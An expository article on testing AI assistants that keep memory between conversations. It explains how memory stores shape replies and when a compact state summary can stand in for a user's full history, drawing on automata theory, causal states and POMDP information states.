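# Testing AI assistants on summaries of user history instead of full histories

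## How many histories can a user have, and how much of one does an assistant see?

AI assistants are chat programs built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, now keep information about their users between conversations, such as an allergy, a job, an unfinished project or a preference for short answers. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different replies, and so can one person who asks it twice, a month apart.

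To test an assistant's safety, a tester usually sends it a set of messages and counts the replies that break a safety requirement, such as a rule against advice that could injure the user. If the assistant has a memory, that count may depend on what the user said weeks earlier, and no tester can try every possible history. But most assistants receive only a small part of a user's history when they answer, so testers can try using short descriptions of histories instead of the full histories. Whether this is sound depends on how past conversations affect later replies.

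### Counting the histories

A *session* is one conversation between a user and an assistant. A *history* is everything the two have said to each other across all sessions, in order.

Suppose a tester sorts sessions into 20 kinds, such as recipe requests, help with work emails, questions about symptoms and complaints about a partner. Each session could be any of the 20, whatever came before it, so there are 20³⁰ possible histories of 30 sessions, or about 1.07 × 10³⁹. Testing a billion of them would cover about one in 10³⁰.

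The number shrinks if some features of a history make no difference. If the order of the sessions does not matter, only how many there were of each kind, a history can be written as a row of 30 sessions sorted by kind, with 19 dividers separating the 20 kinds. The dividers can go in any 19 of the 49 positions, so there are 49! / (19! × 30!) cases, about 1.9 × 10¹³. If repetition does not matter either, the tester needs to know only which kinds have come up. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, minus the one with no sessions, or 1,048,575, which is few enough for a tester to run them all.

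Thirty sessions is a short history. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a memory benchmark called Memora from the simulated lives of ten users. Users averaged 155 sessions in the one-week version and 1,991 in the one-quarter version, with about 16 turns per session. That is about 22 sessions a day, probably more than most people have, but a frequent user would reach 155 sessions within months. The same three counts, still with 20 kinds of session, are as follows.

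| What the tester keeps of the history | 30 sessions | 155 sessions | 1,991 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of every session, in order | 1.07 × 10³⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰¹ | 2.2 × 10²⁵⁹⁰ |
| The number of sessions of each kind | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Which kinds have occurred | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

Ignoring order removes an enormous number of cases, but a long-standing user still has more than the 30-session user had with order included. Only the figures in the last row stop growing. All of the figures are too low, because a single "kind" includes conversations that differ in every sentence.

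The second and third rows rest on a *state summary*, a shorter description of a history that testers use in its place. A state summary is *sufficient* when two histories with the same summary always lead to the same later behaviour, apart from chance variation. For example, a user might say in March that she has given up meat and in June that she eats it again. If the assistant's dinner suggestions follow her latest statement, a list of the kinds of session is not sufficient, because it would be the same if she had made the two statements in the opposite order. Testers cannot establish sufficiency by arithmetic, so they have to look at what the assistant receives.

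### How the past reaches a reply

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which companies normally don't change between sessions. The model also builds up temporary working data during a conversation, but Uddin and colleagues point out that the system discards this data when the conversation ends, and that what the user said earlier has no effect unless something reintroduces it. In ordinary use, then, a user's history affects a reply only through what the product has stored or what it sends to the model along with the question.

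User history reaches the model in four steps. First, the *memory writer*, usually a language model, selects what to keep from a conversation and how to word it. This goes into the *memory store*, which holds saved facts, profiles, notes and searchable past chats. When a new message arrives, a retrieval step picks out some of the store. The product then combines the company's instructions, the retrieved memories and passages, and the current conversation into the *assembled context*, the text the model actually receives. The model writes its answer from this text, and the memory writer may then run again on the result.

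Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory systems, puts this loop into two equations. With the model's weights written inside the brackets, they are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ ; θ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The subscript t numbers the steps, so that t + 1 is the step after t. The first equation covers answering:

- xₜ is the input at step t, which for a chat assistant is the user's message.
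- Mₜ is the memory store as it stands at that moment.
- R is the reading operation. It takes the store and the message and returns the pieces that seem relevant.
- gₜ stands for the goals in force, such as the company's instructions.
- π is the policy, the rule that turns all this into an action. In an assistant, the policy is the language model.
- θ stands for the model's weights, set apart by a semicolon because they stay the same from step to step.
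- aₜ is the resulting action, in a chat the reply.

In the second equation, the operation U writes to and manages the store. It takes the old store, the message, the reply, any feedback from the environment oₜ (such as a web search result), and any reward-like signal rₜ (such as a thumbs-up). It returns the new store, Mₜ₊₁.

For example, a user asking for help with a packing list in May mentions that she has started on a blood thinner. In September she asks which painkiller to buy for a sore knee. Ibuprofen is a common answer, but it raises the risk of serious bleeding for someone on a blood thinner. For the remark in May to protect her, U must have kept it in words that still identify the medicine, R must retrieve it four months later, and the model must use it. R can miss the remark because, as Du observes, the user's immediate message is often a poor search query. Many stores find records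 by similarity of meaning, so "sore knee" may match an old chat about running shoes better than a remark about a blood thinner.

Du also stresses that U does much more than add lines to a file. In a well-designed system it summarises, removes duplicates, ranks items by priority, settles contradictions and deletes. Some designers control U with fixed rules, such as a summary after every so many turns or an expiry date for old records. Others give the model memory commands and let it choose when to use them, and a few recent systems train that choice by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. Whatever the method, the two equations affect each other, because a reply influences what U writes and what U writes influences later replies. A single wrong entry can therefore affect the assistant for a long time.

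The first equation does not include the user's history, which is useful to the tester. If two users have had quite different conversations but the memory writer wrote the same sentences about both, the model receives the same text when they open new sessions with the same question. Any difference between the replies is then due to chance, so the tester can examine one case instead of two.

Du describes the job of agent memory as maintaining a "sufficient statistic" of the interaction history for choosing good actions, subject to limits on computing and storage. That is a designer's standard, whereas a tester needs the memory to predict how the assistant will answer, well or badly. If the memory writer dropped the blood thinner in May, the store is inadequate for the user, but it may still contain everything a tester needs to predict the assistant's bad answer in September.

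### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

In commercial products, the terms of the two equations are more complicated than the notation suggests, beginning with U. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory writer twice. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the latest version, describes the first version, from April 2024, as a list of saved facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from many past chats without a request. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on that process and also updates entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore later becomes a note that the trip took place.

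That last feature complicates testing because the store can change while the user is away. Its content depends on the date as well as on what the user said, so U would need the date as an input.

Claude, by contrast, saves memory as separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The older version, which some business customers still have, combines the user's chats into one summary every 24 hours. This matters when simulating a user who has several sessions in one day, because only the topic version starts the evening session from a profile that already includes the morning one.

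Gemini's store includes facts the user has asked it to save, and Gemini can also draw on past chats. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Google began offering a page in November 2026 that shows users what Gemini has retained and lets them edit or delete it. India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* adds that the page sorts entries into categories such as work, friends and interests and keeps a record of changes. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

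Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries that 80 users donated. ChatGPT created about 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained what the researchers classed as psychological insights, such as traits, motives and states of mind. The researchers could trace about 84% directly to something the user had said, but the origin of the rest was less clear. The sample is small and the users volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. Still, they suggest that testers who write realistic memories by hand should include guesses about the user as well as the user's own statements.

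Some of the memory store never passed through a chat with the assistant. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini can use Gmail, Google Photos, search records and YouTube history if the user connects them. In *Make the switch*, Google invites people to bring memories over from a rival assistant. The user asks the other assistant for a summary of their preferences and pastes it into Gemini, which saves the details. Anthropic offers a similar experimental import. A new user's store can therefore begin with a summary, written by another company's model, of conversations the assistant never had. A full record of a user's history with one assistant may not be enough to work out its memory store.

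The reading operation R is selective in all three products. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. On paid plans, Claude can search old conversations through a tool call, a request from the model to another piece of software, which appears on screen. In September 2025 the developer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found two that read past conversations, one that searched them by content and one that fetched the most recent.

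*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's description of the system behind Gemini's personal answers, gives the model's input limit as one million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A user's emails and photos alone often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude, so Google finds the pieces relevant to a request and fits them into the model's input, which it calls context packing. Venkatachary acknowledges that this can go wrong. Gemini may treat an upcoming deadline as past, attribute a brother's taste in music to the user, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said that they do not usually eat steak. In the last case, the correct information may well be stored.

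Projects, which are folders of related chats, divide a user's history further. Claude gives each project its own memory and summary, and searches within a project cover only that project's chats. ChatGPT offers a project-only setting with the same effect. One person can therefore have several memory stores with one assistant, and a test of the main store does not cover the others.

### Deletion, and what the documentation leaves out

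Testers can most easily misjudge what an assistant still has when a user has tried to delete something. In ChatGPT, a saved memory survives the deletion of the chat it came from, and OpenAI tells users who want a fact gone to remove it from both, and from every other source that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references to a fact but doesn't delete the original. Deleting a chat doesn't remove the related entries from Claude's current memory, but in the older version the daily summary drops what came from that chat. For Gemini, Google describes two steps, disconnecting the app and deleting the chat, because a fact may remain in one after the user deals with the other. A change inside a connected app may take days to show in Gemini.

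Each company also offers chats that don't add to memory, and testers might assume these start without any user history. Claude's incognito chats are not saved to memory or chat history. ChatGPT's temporary chats never write to memory, but they can read from it unless the user chooses the unpersonalised form at the start.

Users can inspect much of this, but not always all of it. Anthropic says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor behind it. Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label marking the use of saved information is occasionally wrong.

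The help pages omit several details that a tester would want first: the text of an assembled context, the instructions that govern the memory writer, and how the retrieval step ranks memories. Anthropic does not specify whether every saved topic enters every conversation. OpenAI gives no schedule for its background process and no figure for how much it retains, although *Dreaming* mentions a larger capacity for paying users. The companies' own staff can presumably look all this up, but outside testers have to infer it from the replies or build their own memory system and hope it resembles the commercial one.

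### What else carries the past

Information from a user's history reaches the assistant mainly through the memory store, but there are other routes. The *state* is all the carried-over information that affects the assistant's later behaviour, and it can include more than the memory page shows.

Safety systems may keep their own notes on users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety summaries, which hold brief facts from earlier conversations for use in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps these summaries separate from personalisation, and switching Memory off does not disable this use of context. An empty memory page therefore does not prove that the assistant has no stored context, especially in conversations about suicide or violence, which testers care about most.

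A product could also route a conversation to a different model because of something in the account's past. The past would then change θ for that user while Mₜ stayed the same. The three companies' help pages on memory do not mention routing, so an outside tester cannot tell from them whether it happens.

Model updates change θ for every user. When OpenAI published its work on safety summaries in May 2026, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and results for a memory store tested with that model may not hold for its successor. Some of users' history also reaches the assistant through these updates. OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user opts out, and Venkatachary says that Google trains on prompts and responses in Gemini, though not directly on the Gmail inbox or photo library. Any one person's chats probably have little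 influence on a new model.

The memory writer also changes. In 2026 Anthropic moved users from its daily summaries to topics, and gave them until 9 September to export the old memory in case the migration had lost something. ChatGPT users who have the option can switch between the old list of saved facts and the new system. So the same history can produce different stores depending on the date or a setting. A tester who wants repeatable results has to record the model version, the memory version and the settings along with the state.

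Within a session, the model also receives the conversation so far. If the conversation gets very long, the product may use *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary so that the whole fits the input limit.

### A profile with 6,561 states

Real memory stores are mostly free text, so their possible contents are hard to count. As a simplified example, suppose an assistant keeps only a profile of eight fields, each of which is either blank or holds one of two values.

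| Field | Blank, or one of these |
|---|---|
| Age | under 18; adult |
| Household | lives alone; lives with others |
| Health | no known condition; takes daily medicine |
| Recent mood | steady; low |
| Money | secure; in debt |
| Medical knowledge | layperson; health professional |
| Preferred tone | frank; gentle |
| Use of the assistant | occasional tasks; daily confidant |

Eight fields with three possibilities each give 3⁸ = 6,561 profiles, including the entirely blank profile of a new user. The tester places each profile in the assembled context and sends a *probe*, a fixed test message such as the question about a painkiller for a sore knee. Because a model's replies vary between attempts, the tester repeats each probe and calculates the *failure rate*, the share of replies that break the safety requirement. Testing every profile with 50 probes and ten attempts at each takes 3,280,500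 replies. This is a large job that software can finish but a panel of human readers can't.

The number of profiles is small only because each profile has few fields. Every further field with three possibilities triples the count, and 20 such fields would give about 3.5 billion profiles. This is the same exponential growth that made histories impossible to test, except that it depends on the number of fields instead of the number of sessions. A tester could leave out profiles that no real course of use would produce and test only the *reachable states*. A profile can be reachable even if it describes almost no real user. For example, hardly any user under 18 is a health professional, but a memory writer could record a teenager as one after the teenager asked for help with a parent's work.

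The grouping is also coarse. If all 1.07 × 10³⁹ ordered histories from the first count ended in one of the 6,561 profiles, each profile would stand for about 1.6 × 10³⁵ histories on average. Testing a profile tests all of its histories only if the assistant responds to the same probe in the same way for every one of them.

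## When can a summary stand in for a history without losing anything?

A tester who uses one profile in place of 1.6 × 10³⁵ histories needs the assistant to treat all of those histories alike. Two histories are *equivalent* if, when both users send the same messages from now on, each possible reply has the same chance for both users, whatever the messages are and however long the exchange lasts. The tester can treat equivalent histories as one. If some series of messages would make a reply more likely for one user than the other, even a series that takes ten sessions to send, a lossless summary has to distinguish the two histories.

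### Histories that no later message can distinguish

This definition comes from the theory of automata, which are simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between internal states. In the late 1950s the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode found how many states a machine needs to accept certain strings of symbols and reject all others. They counted two strings as equivalent if adding the same symbols to the end of both could never make one acceptable and the other unacceptable. The smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class of equivalent strings. If there are infinitely many classes, no machine with a finite number of states can accept and reject the right strings.

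The same count works for very simple assistants. Suppose an assistant follows the user's latest statement about diet and ignores everything else. Its histories fall into three classes (the user last claimed to eat meat, last claimed not to, or never raised the subject), and there are still three after 1,991 sessions. Now suppose a second assistant is blunt with users who have complained in more sessions than they have thanked it, and gentle with everyone else. A user three complaints ahead and a user seven ahead both get blunt replies today, but after five sessions of thanks only the second user still does. The tester therefore needs the exact difference between the two counts. That difference can take any of 311 values after 155 sessions, and the number of possible values grows without limit as sessions are added.

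Language models reply partly by chance, so histories have to be compared by the probabilities of what follows, not by acceptance and rejection. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, did this for processes that produce a series of random symbols. They put two histories in the same class, called a *causal state*, when every possible future has the same probability after both. The classes can be found in steps, by grouping histories according to the probabilities of the next symbol, then splitting the groups according to the next two symbols, the next three, and so on. Stopping early may merge histories that differ later, and a tester who sends one probe per history has stopped at the first step. In the older version of Claude's memory, for instance, which combines a user's chats once every 24 hours, two users could get the same replies in every new session today and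 different ones tomorrow.

Causal states group together histories that give the same probabilities for the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that these states predict the future as well as the entire past does, and that no simpler set of states can. If a state mixes histories from two causal states, someone who knows only that state cannot tell which probabilities apply, and so is less certain about the future. Any other set of states that predicts equally well can therefore split causal states but cannot combine parts of two, except for histories with zero probability. A summary that merges causal states gives a tester wrong answers, and splitting them adds unnecessary tests.

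Equivalent histories also stay equivalent when the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise, some later series of symbols would be more likely after one extended history than after the other. The added symbol followed by that series would then have different probabilities after the two original histories, which contradicts their equivalence. So the current class and the next symbol determine the next class, and updating the class doesn't require the full history.

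The processes in this theory take no input, whereas an assistant answers messages. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the theory to systems that turn one series into another. It groups together histories that give the same probabilities of future outputs for any future inputs, and proves that the resulting states are again optimal.

For a real assistant, exact equivalence is probably rare. Almost any change to the text a language model receives will slightly shift the probabilities of its next words, so two users whose memory stores differ by one adjective are unlikely to be equivalent. But a safety tester only needs to predict whether a reply will break the safety requirement.

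### Two conditions on a state summary

Write h for a user's history and σ(h) for the state summary that the tester makes from it. Let x stand for the user's messages in the next session, which the tester fixes in advance. Two probabilities matter:

- f(h, x) is the probability that the assistant fails, meaning that it breaks the safety requirement, during that session.
- P(s′ | h, x) is the probability that the state summary after the session is s′.

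The *reply condition* is that f(h, x) is the same for all histories with the same summary, so we can write it as f(σ(h), x). The *update condition* is that P(s′ | h, x) is also the same for all histories with the same summary, so we can write it as P(s′ | σ(h), x). Both conditions must hold for every history and every x.

Together, the conditions imply that the failure probability in every later session depends on the history h only through its summary σ(h). The proof is by induction. Let Fₖ(h; x₁, …, xₖ) be the probability that the assistant fails in the k-th session from now if the user sends x₁ in the next session, x₂ in the one after, and so on. For k = 1, this is f(h, x₁), which depends on h only through σ(h) by the reply condition.

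Now suppose that the claim is true for k sessions, and consider k + 1. After the next session the user has a longer history h′, and k sessions remain. By assumption, the failure probability in the last of them depends only on the new summary s′ = σ(h′). Averaging over the possible new summaries gives

Fₖ₊₁(h; x₁, …, xₖ₊₁) = Σ P(s′ | h, x₁) · Fₖ(s′; x₂, …, xₖ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all values of s′. By the update condition, P(s′ | h, x₁) depends on h only through σ(h). Everything else on the right depends on s′ and the messages alone. So the left side, too, depends on h only through σ(h), and the claim holds for k + 1.

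The result covers the failure probability of each session separately, but not questions that span sessions, such as how likely a user is to meet at least one failure. Suppose that after either of two histories the assistant fails in the next session with probability ½, and the state then becomes A or B, each with probability ½. In the session after that, the assistant never fails from A and always fails from B. With the first history, a failure leads to A and a pass leads to B, so the user meets exactly one failure. With the second, a failure leads to B and a pass leads to A, so the user meets either two failures or none. Both users face a failure probability of ½ in each session. To rule this out, the tester has to apply the update condition separately to sessions that contain a failure and sessions that don't.

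The conditions also suggest how to find the coarsest summary that meets them. The tester would start by grouping histories that have the same failure probability for every x, then split any group whose members have different chances of moving into some other group, and repeat until nothing splits. In theory this works for any system with finitely many cases. Nobody can run it on all the histories of a commercial assistant, but it shows that two histories can be merged only if they have both the same failure probabilities and the same chances of moving into each group.

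### Information states

Control engineers arrived at much the same conditions while working on a different problem. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) describes a doctor who can see a patient's complaints and test results but not the disease itself, and who must choose at each step whether to wait, test or treat. A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a mathematical model of this kind of situation, in which an agent receives observations and rewards and must choose actions with incomplete information about a hidden state.

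The doctor could always consult the complete record of actions and observations. Hauskrecht calls this record, together with the doctor's initial beliefs, the complete information state, and notes that it is a trivial case. A *sufficient information state* is a shorter description that the doctor can update using only its previous value, the latest action and the new observation. It must give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the next observation as the complete record would. In the standard model, the probability of each possible disease is enough. Two patients with different test records but the same probabilities need the same treatment, and the list of probabilities doesn't grow with each visit.

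Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, drop the hidden state from the definition. Their information state is a function of the history that is sufficient to compute the expected reward and to predict its own next value. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write this as two equations:

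E[Rₜ | Hₜ, Aₜ] = r(σ(Hₜ), Aₜ)

P(Zₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Aₜ) = P(Zₜ₊₁ | σ(Hₜ), Aₜ)

Here Hₜ is the history up to step t, Aₜ the action, Rₜ the reward and E the expected value. Zₜ₊₁ is the next value of the compressed state, and σ is the function that compresses the history. When the equations are applied to an assistant, the tester is the agent and the assistant is the system the agent observes.

| In control theory | In testing an assistant |
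|---|---|
| Action | The user's messages in the next session |
| Observation | The assistant's replies |
| Reward | 1 if the assistant fails, 0 if not |
| Information state | A state summary that meets both conditions |

With these substitutions, the equations are the reply condition and the update condition. Sinha and Mahajan show that an agent who chooses each action from the information state alone can do as well as one who uses the entire history. So a tester looking for the course of conversation that produces the most failures, with later failures counting for slightly less, can choose each session's messages from the current state alone without doing worse.

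Sinha and Mahajan show that not every natural summary qualifies, using the most recent few observations and actions as a simple counterexample. For an assistant with memory, the last ten sessions would miss an allergy that the user mentioned in the first session and the memory store still holds. But Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) prove in *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* that short windows are nearly optimal when the system has filter stability, which means roughly that the agent's old beliefs stop mattering as new observations come in. A memory store that keeps saved facts until the user deletes them does not behave this way, though one with expiry dates might.

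### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. In their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a chain *lumpable* if its states can be merged into groups and the result is still a Markov chain, whatever state the process starts in. This holds exactly when all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups.

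Suppose an assistant's memory store has only three possible contents, every user sends the same messages in every session, and the probabilities of moving from one to another are as follows.

| Store now | Low mood, lives alone | Low mood, lives with others | Steady mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood, lives alone | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Low mood, lives with others | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Steady mood | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

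Suppose a tester wants to drop the household from the summary and keep only the mood. The two low-mood stores have different transition probabilities within the low-mood group, but each has a 0.3 chance of changing to steady, so merging them is sound. If the assistant fails in 4% of low-mood sessions, whatever the household, and 1% of steady ones, the sum from the induction proof gives any low-mood user a failure probability of 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.1% in the session after next.

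Now suppose users who live with others have a 0.6 chance of returning to a steady mood. Their failure probability in the session after next falls to 2.2%, but it stays at 3.1% for those who live alone. The mood is no longer a sufficient summary, even though the household makes no difference to any single session. Lumpability is the update condition for one fixed kind of session, so a tester who wants to cover several kinds has to check it for each.

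### What the user says next

So far the tester has chosen the messages. That is enough to find out how an assistant would respond to a given course of use, but not how often real users encounter failures, because that also depends on what they choose to say.

Suppose two users have identical memory stores, and with that store the assistant never fails on recipe questions but fails on 10% of questions about doses. One user asks about doses in one of every 50 sessions. The other asks about them in half of their sessions, because of a worsening illness that the store doesn't record. Their failure rates are 0.2% and 5%, even though the assistant treats them identically and both of the earlier conditions hold.

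To predict real failure rates from the summary, the tester needs a third condition, the *user condition*, which is that the probability of each possible next set of messages, P(x | h), also depends only on σ(h). The actual failure probability in the next session is then

Σ P(x | σ(h)) · f(σ(h), x),

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. The user condition must also cover how people react during a session, since what someone types second usually depends on the first reply.

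The difference corresponds to the two versions of the theory of causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory would treat the whole conversation as a single process, so the future includes the user's words, and the state must keep everything in the history that helps predict them. If one instead treats the user's messages as inputs, the state has to keep only what affects the replies. The user condition is much harder to meet because an assistant's maker decides what the assistant stores but not what the user remembers, and long use may change what people ask.

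### What an assistant's state contains

For a single reply, the assembled context can replace the full history without losing anything, because the model receives nothing else about the user. The tester has to include everything the product sends to the model, along with any stored notes that a separate safety system or router uses.

The assembled context is not sufficient even for the rest of the same session. In the example of the user who takes a blood thinner, her question about a sore knee might not retrieve the remark about the medicine, but a second message that mentions bruising might. Another user whose store lacks only that remark could therefore have the same assembled context and get the same first reply, but a different second reply. To predict the second reply, the tester needs the whole memory store.

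The tester needs the whole store for later sessions too. Du's second equation, which gives the next store, has the form of the update condition. Alongside the store, the state has to include the date, the memory settings, and the versions of the model and the memory writer. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) also requires the state to determine which actions are available, which testers could easily overlook. Only users who have connected Gmail can ask about an email, so the list of connected apps is also part of the state.

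Hauskrecht notes that the probabilities of the hidden states are no longer sufficient when observations or actions reach the system late. The same thing happens when a memory writer runs in the background. A finished chat doesn't change the store until the next run, so the state must include the chats still waiting. If the writer rereads old chats each time it runs, those chats are also part of the state for as long as the company keeps them.

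Search over past chats has an even larger effect, because it can make every history distinct. Suppose an assistant can search everything a user has ever said, and two histories differ in one sentence from two years ago. The user can ask the assistant to find that conversation and repeat the sentence. If the search works, the replies differ, so the histories are not equivalent. The same argument applies to any other difference, including a difference in order if the search results carry dates. Each history is then equivalent only to itself, so the exact state is the whole archive and the tester is back to 10³⁹ cases. This is true even if the assistant searches only occasionally, because equivalence has to hold for every message the user might send.

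Not all of those differences affect safety. A searchable chat about a holiday in Portugal makes a history unique, but it may not change the probability of any failure. The reply condition and the update condition refer only to failures and to the summary itself, so a summary far smaller than the archive might still meet them. Whether it does depends on the assistant, the safety requirement and the messages that the tester allows. No product's design guarantees that it will once old chats are searchable.

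### One profile, two failure rates

Suppose an assistant keeps a short profile of each user and can also search past chats. Two equally large groups of users have identical profiles, in which the health field reads "takes daily medicine". All of them take a blood thinner and once mentioned it by name. Users in the *found* group mentioned it in a chat about their health, which the search usually finds when they ask about painkillers. Users in the *missed* group mentioned it in a chat about packing for a trip, which the search usually misses. The assistant fails on 2% of probes for the found group and 20% for the missed group.

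A tester who draws users at random from this profile and sends them probes will get a failure rate of 11%. More probes make this figure more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at 10,000 probes, but no individual user has a failure rate of 11%.

The tester's 11% is correct as an average, but only while the two groups are the same size. If nine users in ten belong to the found group, the failure rate for the same profile is 3.8%, and if nine in ten belong to the missed group, it is 18.2%. A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from its own experience which actions lead to good results. Sinha and Mahajan describe a method that learns a value for each action in each compressed state. They point out that when the compressed state isn't an information state, the learned values depend on how the program behaved while it gathered the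 experience. Likewise, the tester's 11% depends on how the test users arrived at the profile.

Predictions over several sessions are wrong even if the groups stay equal. The following figures assume one probe in each of ten sessions and no change in anyone's state.

| | Found group | Missed group | True average | Predicted from 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in one session | 2% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
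| At least one failure in ten sessions | 18.3% | 89.3% | 53.8% | 68.8% |

The prediction is too high because it spreads the failures evenly over all users, when most of them fall on the same half. A tester could look for this by checking whether one failure makes another more likely. Of every 22 failures, 20 come from the missed group, so a user who has just had a failure has an 18.4% chance of another in the next session. If the summary were sufficient and the state did not change, the earlier failure would not affect that chance.

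### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real summaries will break the conditions at least slightly, so the tester needs to know how quickly small errors grow. Suppose the tester has a table that gives, for every state and every x, a predicted failure probability and predicted probabilities for the next state. Let ε be the largest error in the failure probabilities. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probability that the next state falls in any particular set of states, after a session without a failure. This measure is called total variation distance. Kara and colleagues define it as twice as large, so their values would need to be halved here.

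Now let D(T) be the largest possible error in the predicted chance of at least one failure in T sessions. For a single session, D(1) is at most ε. For T sessions, the error has three sources:

- The failure probability in the first session can be wrong by ε.
- The probabilities of the next state can be wrong by δ. In every state the chance of a later failure lies between 0 and 1, so this changes the average over states by at most δ.
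- The prediction for the remaining T − 1 sessions can be wrong by D(T − 1).

Therefore D(T) ≤ ε + δ + D(T − 1). Applying this repeatedly, down to the last session, gives

D(T) ≤ Tε + (T − 1)δ ≤ T(ε + δ).

With ε = δ = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.2. A tester would have trouble measuring errors this small, yet if the table predicts a 1% chance of at least one failure in 100 sessions, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 21%. To bring the bound down to 0.001, ε + δ would have to be no more than 0.00001. Showing with 95% confidence that even one failure rate is below half of that, 0.000005, takes about 600,000 attempts without a failure. For the 6,561 profiles in the earlier example, that is 3.9 billion replies per probe.

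The bound is a worst case, in which every error points the same way and a wrong prediction of the next state does the greatest possible harm. Sinha and Mahajan's version is more refined. It concerns a total of rewards in which each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ a little below 1, and for a fixed way of choosing actions the error is at most

[ε + γ δ ρ(V)] / (1 − γ).

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) takes the place of T, and equals 100 when γ is 0.99. The term ρ(V) measures how much the expected future total V varies from state to state. If V is similar in all states, mistaking one state for another matters little. Likewise, if the chance of a later failure never differs by more than 0.1 between states, the bound of 0.2 falls to about 0.11, nearly all of which comes from ε.

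When a tester uses the table to search for the most harmful messages, the error can double, because the table may overestimate the harm of the messages the tester picks and underestimate the harm of the worst ones. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) presents a theory for safety-critical systems that uses the set of possible outcomes without their probabilities, so its bounds apply to the worst case instead of the average. The theory would probably not help much with language models, which generate words by random sampling and so have at least a tiny chance of producing almost any reply.

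Predictions are more useful when errors are proportional to the failure rate. Suppose the update condition holds exactly and every failure probability in the table is within a factor of two of the truth. Then, by the same kind of induction, the predicted chance of at least one failure is also within a factor of two, whether for 100 sessions or 1,000. A predicted 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 2%, rather than zero to 21%. In the blood-thinner example, the rate of 11% is 5.5 times too high for the found group, and the ten-session prediction of 68.8% is about 3.8 times too high. To use this version, a tester has to know that the merged histories have similar failure rates, which can't be learned from a failure rate for the whole profile.

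## How is an assistant tested on stored memories, and what have such tests found?

The reply condition is about f, the probability that the assistant fails when a user in a given state sends given messages. Testers estimate f by putting an assistant into a state, sending it messages and counting how often it fails. For an assistant with a memory store, the procedure has five steps.

1. Create a memory store. The tester can replay conversations through the memory writer, or write the memories by hand and place them straight into the model's input.
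2. Freeze the store. The frozen copy is called a *snapshot*.
3. Send a fixed set of probes, with the memory writer switched off. Otherwise the second probe would meet a store that already contained the first.
4. Send the same probes to the same model, with the same settings but no memory.
5. Compare the two sets of replies and count the failures that memory added.

In Du's notation, the test runs the reading operation R and the policy π but never the writing operation U. So it measures how the assistant replies from a given store but not how the store changes afterwards, which the update condition covers.

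There are two ways to count added failures in the last step. Suppose that out of 100 probes, 10 fail without memory, 25 fail with it, and 8 fail both times. The failure rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but a tester who compares each pair of replies will report 17 added failures, because this method ignores the 2 probes that failed only without memory. Chance also inflates the paired count. If a model fails on 20% of attempts with or without memory, 16% of pairs (0.2 × 0.8) will still show a failure only in the run with memory. A tester who counts pairs therefore needs further evidence that memory caused the failure.

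### Snapshots of a growing memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used this procedure to test whether an assistant becomes less safe as its memory fills with ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Most of their tests concern office assistants that answer an organisation's email. They generated about 4,000 interactions each for a medical practice and a university registrar, and took real emails from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

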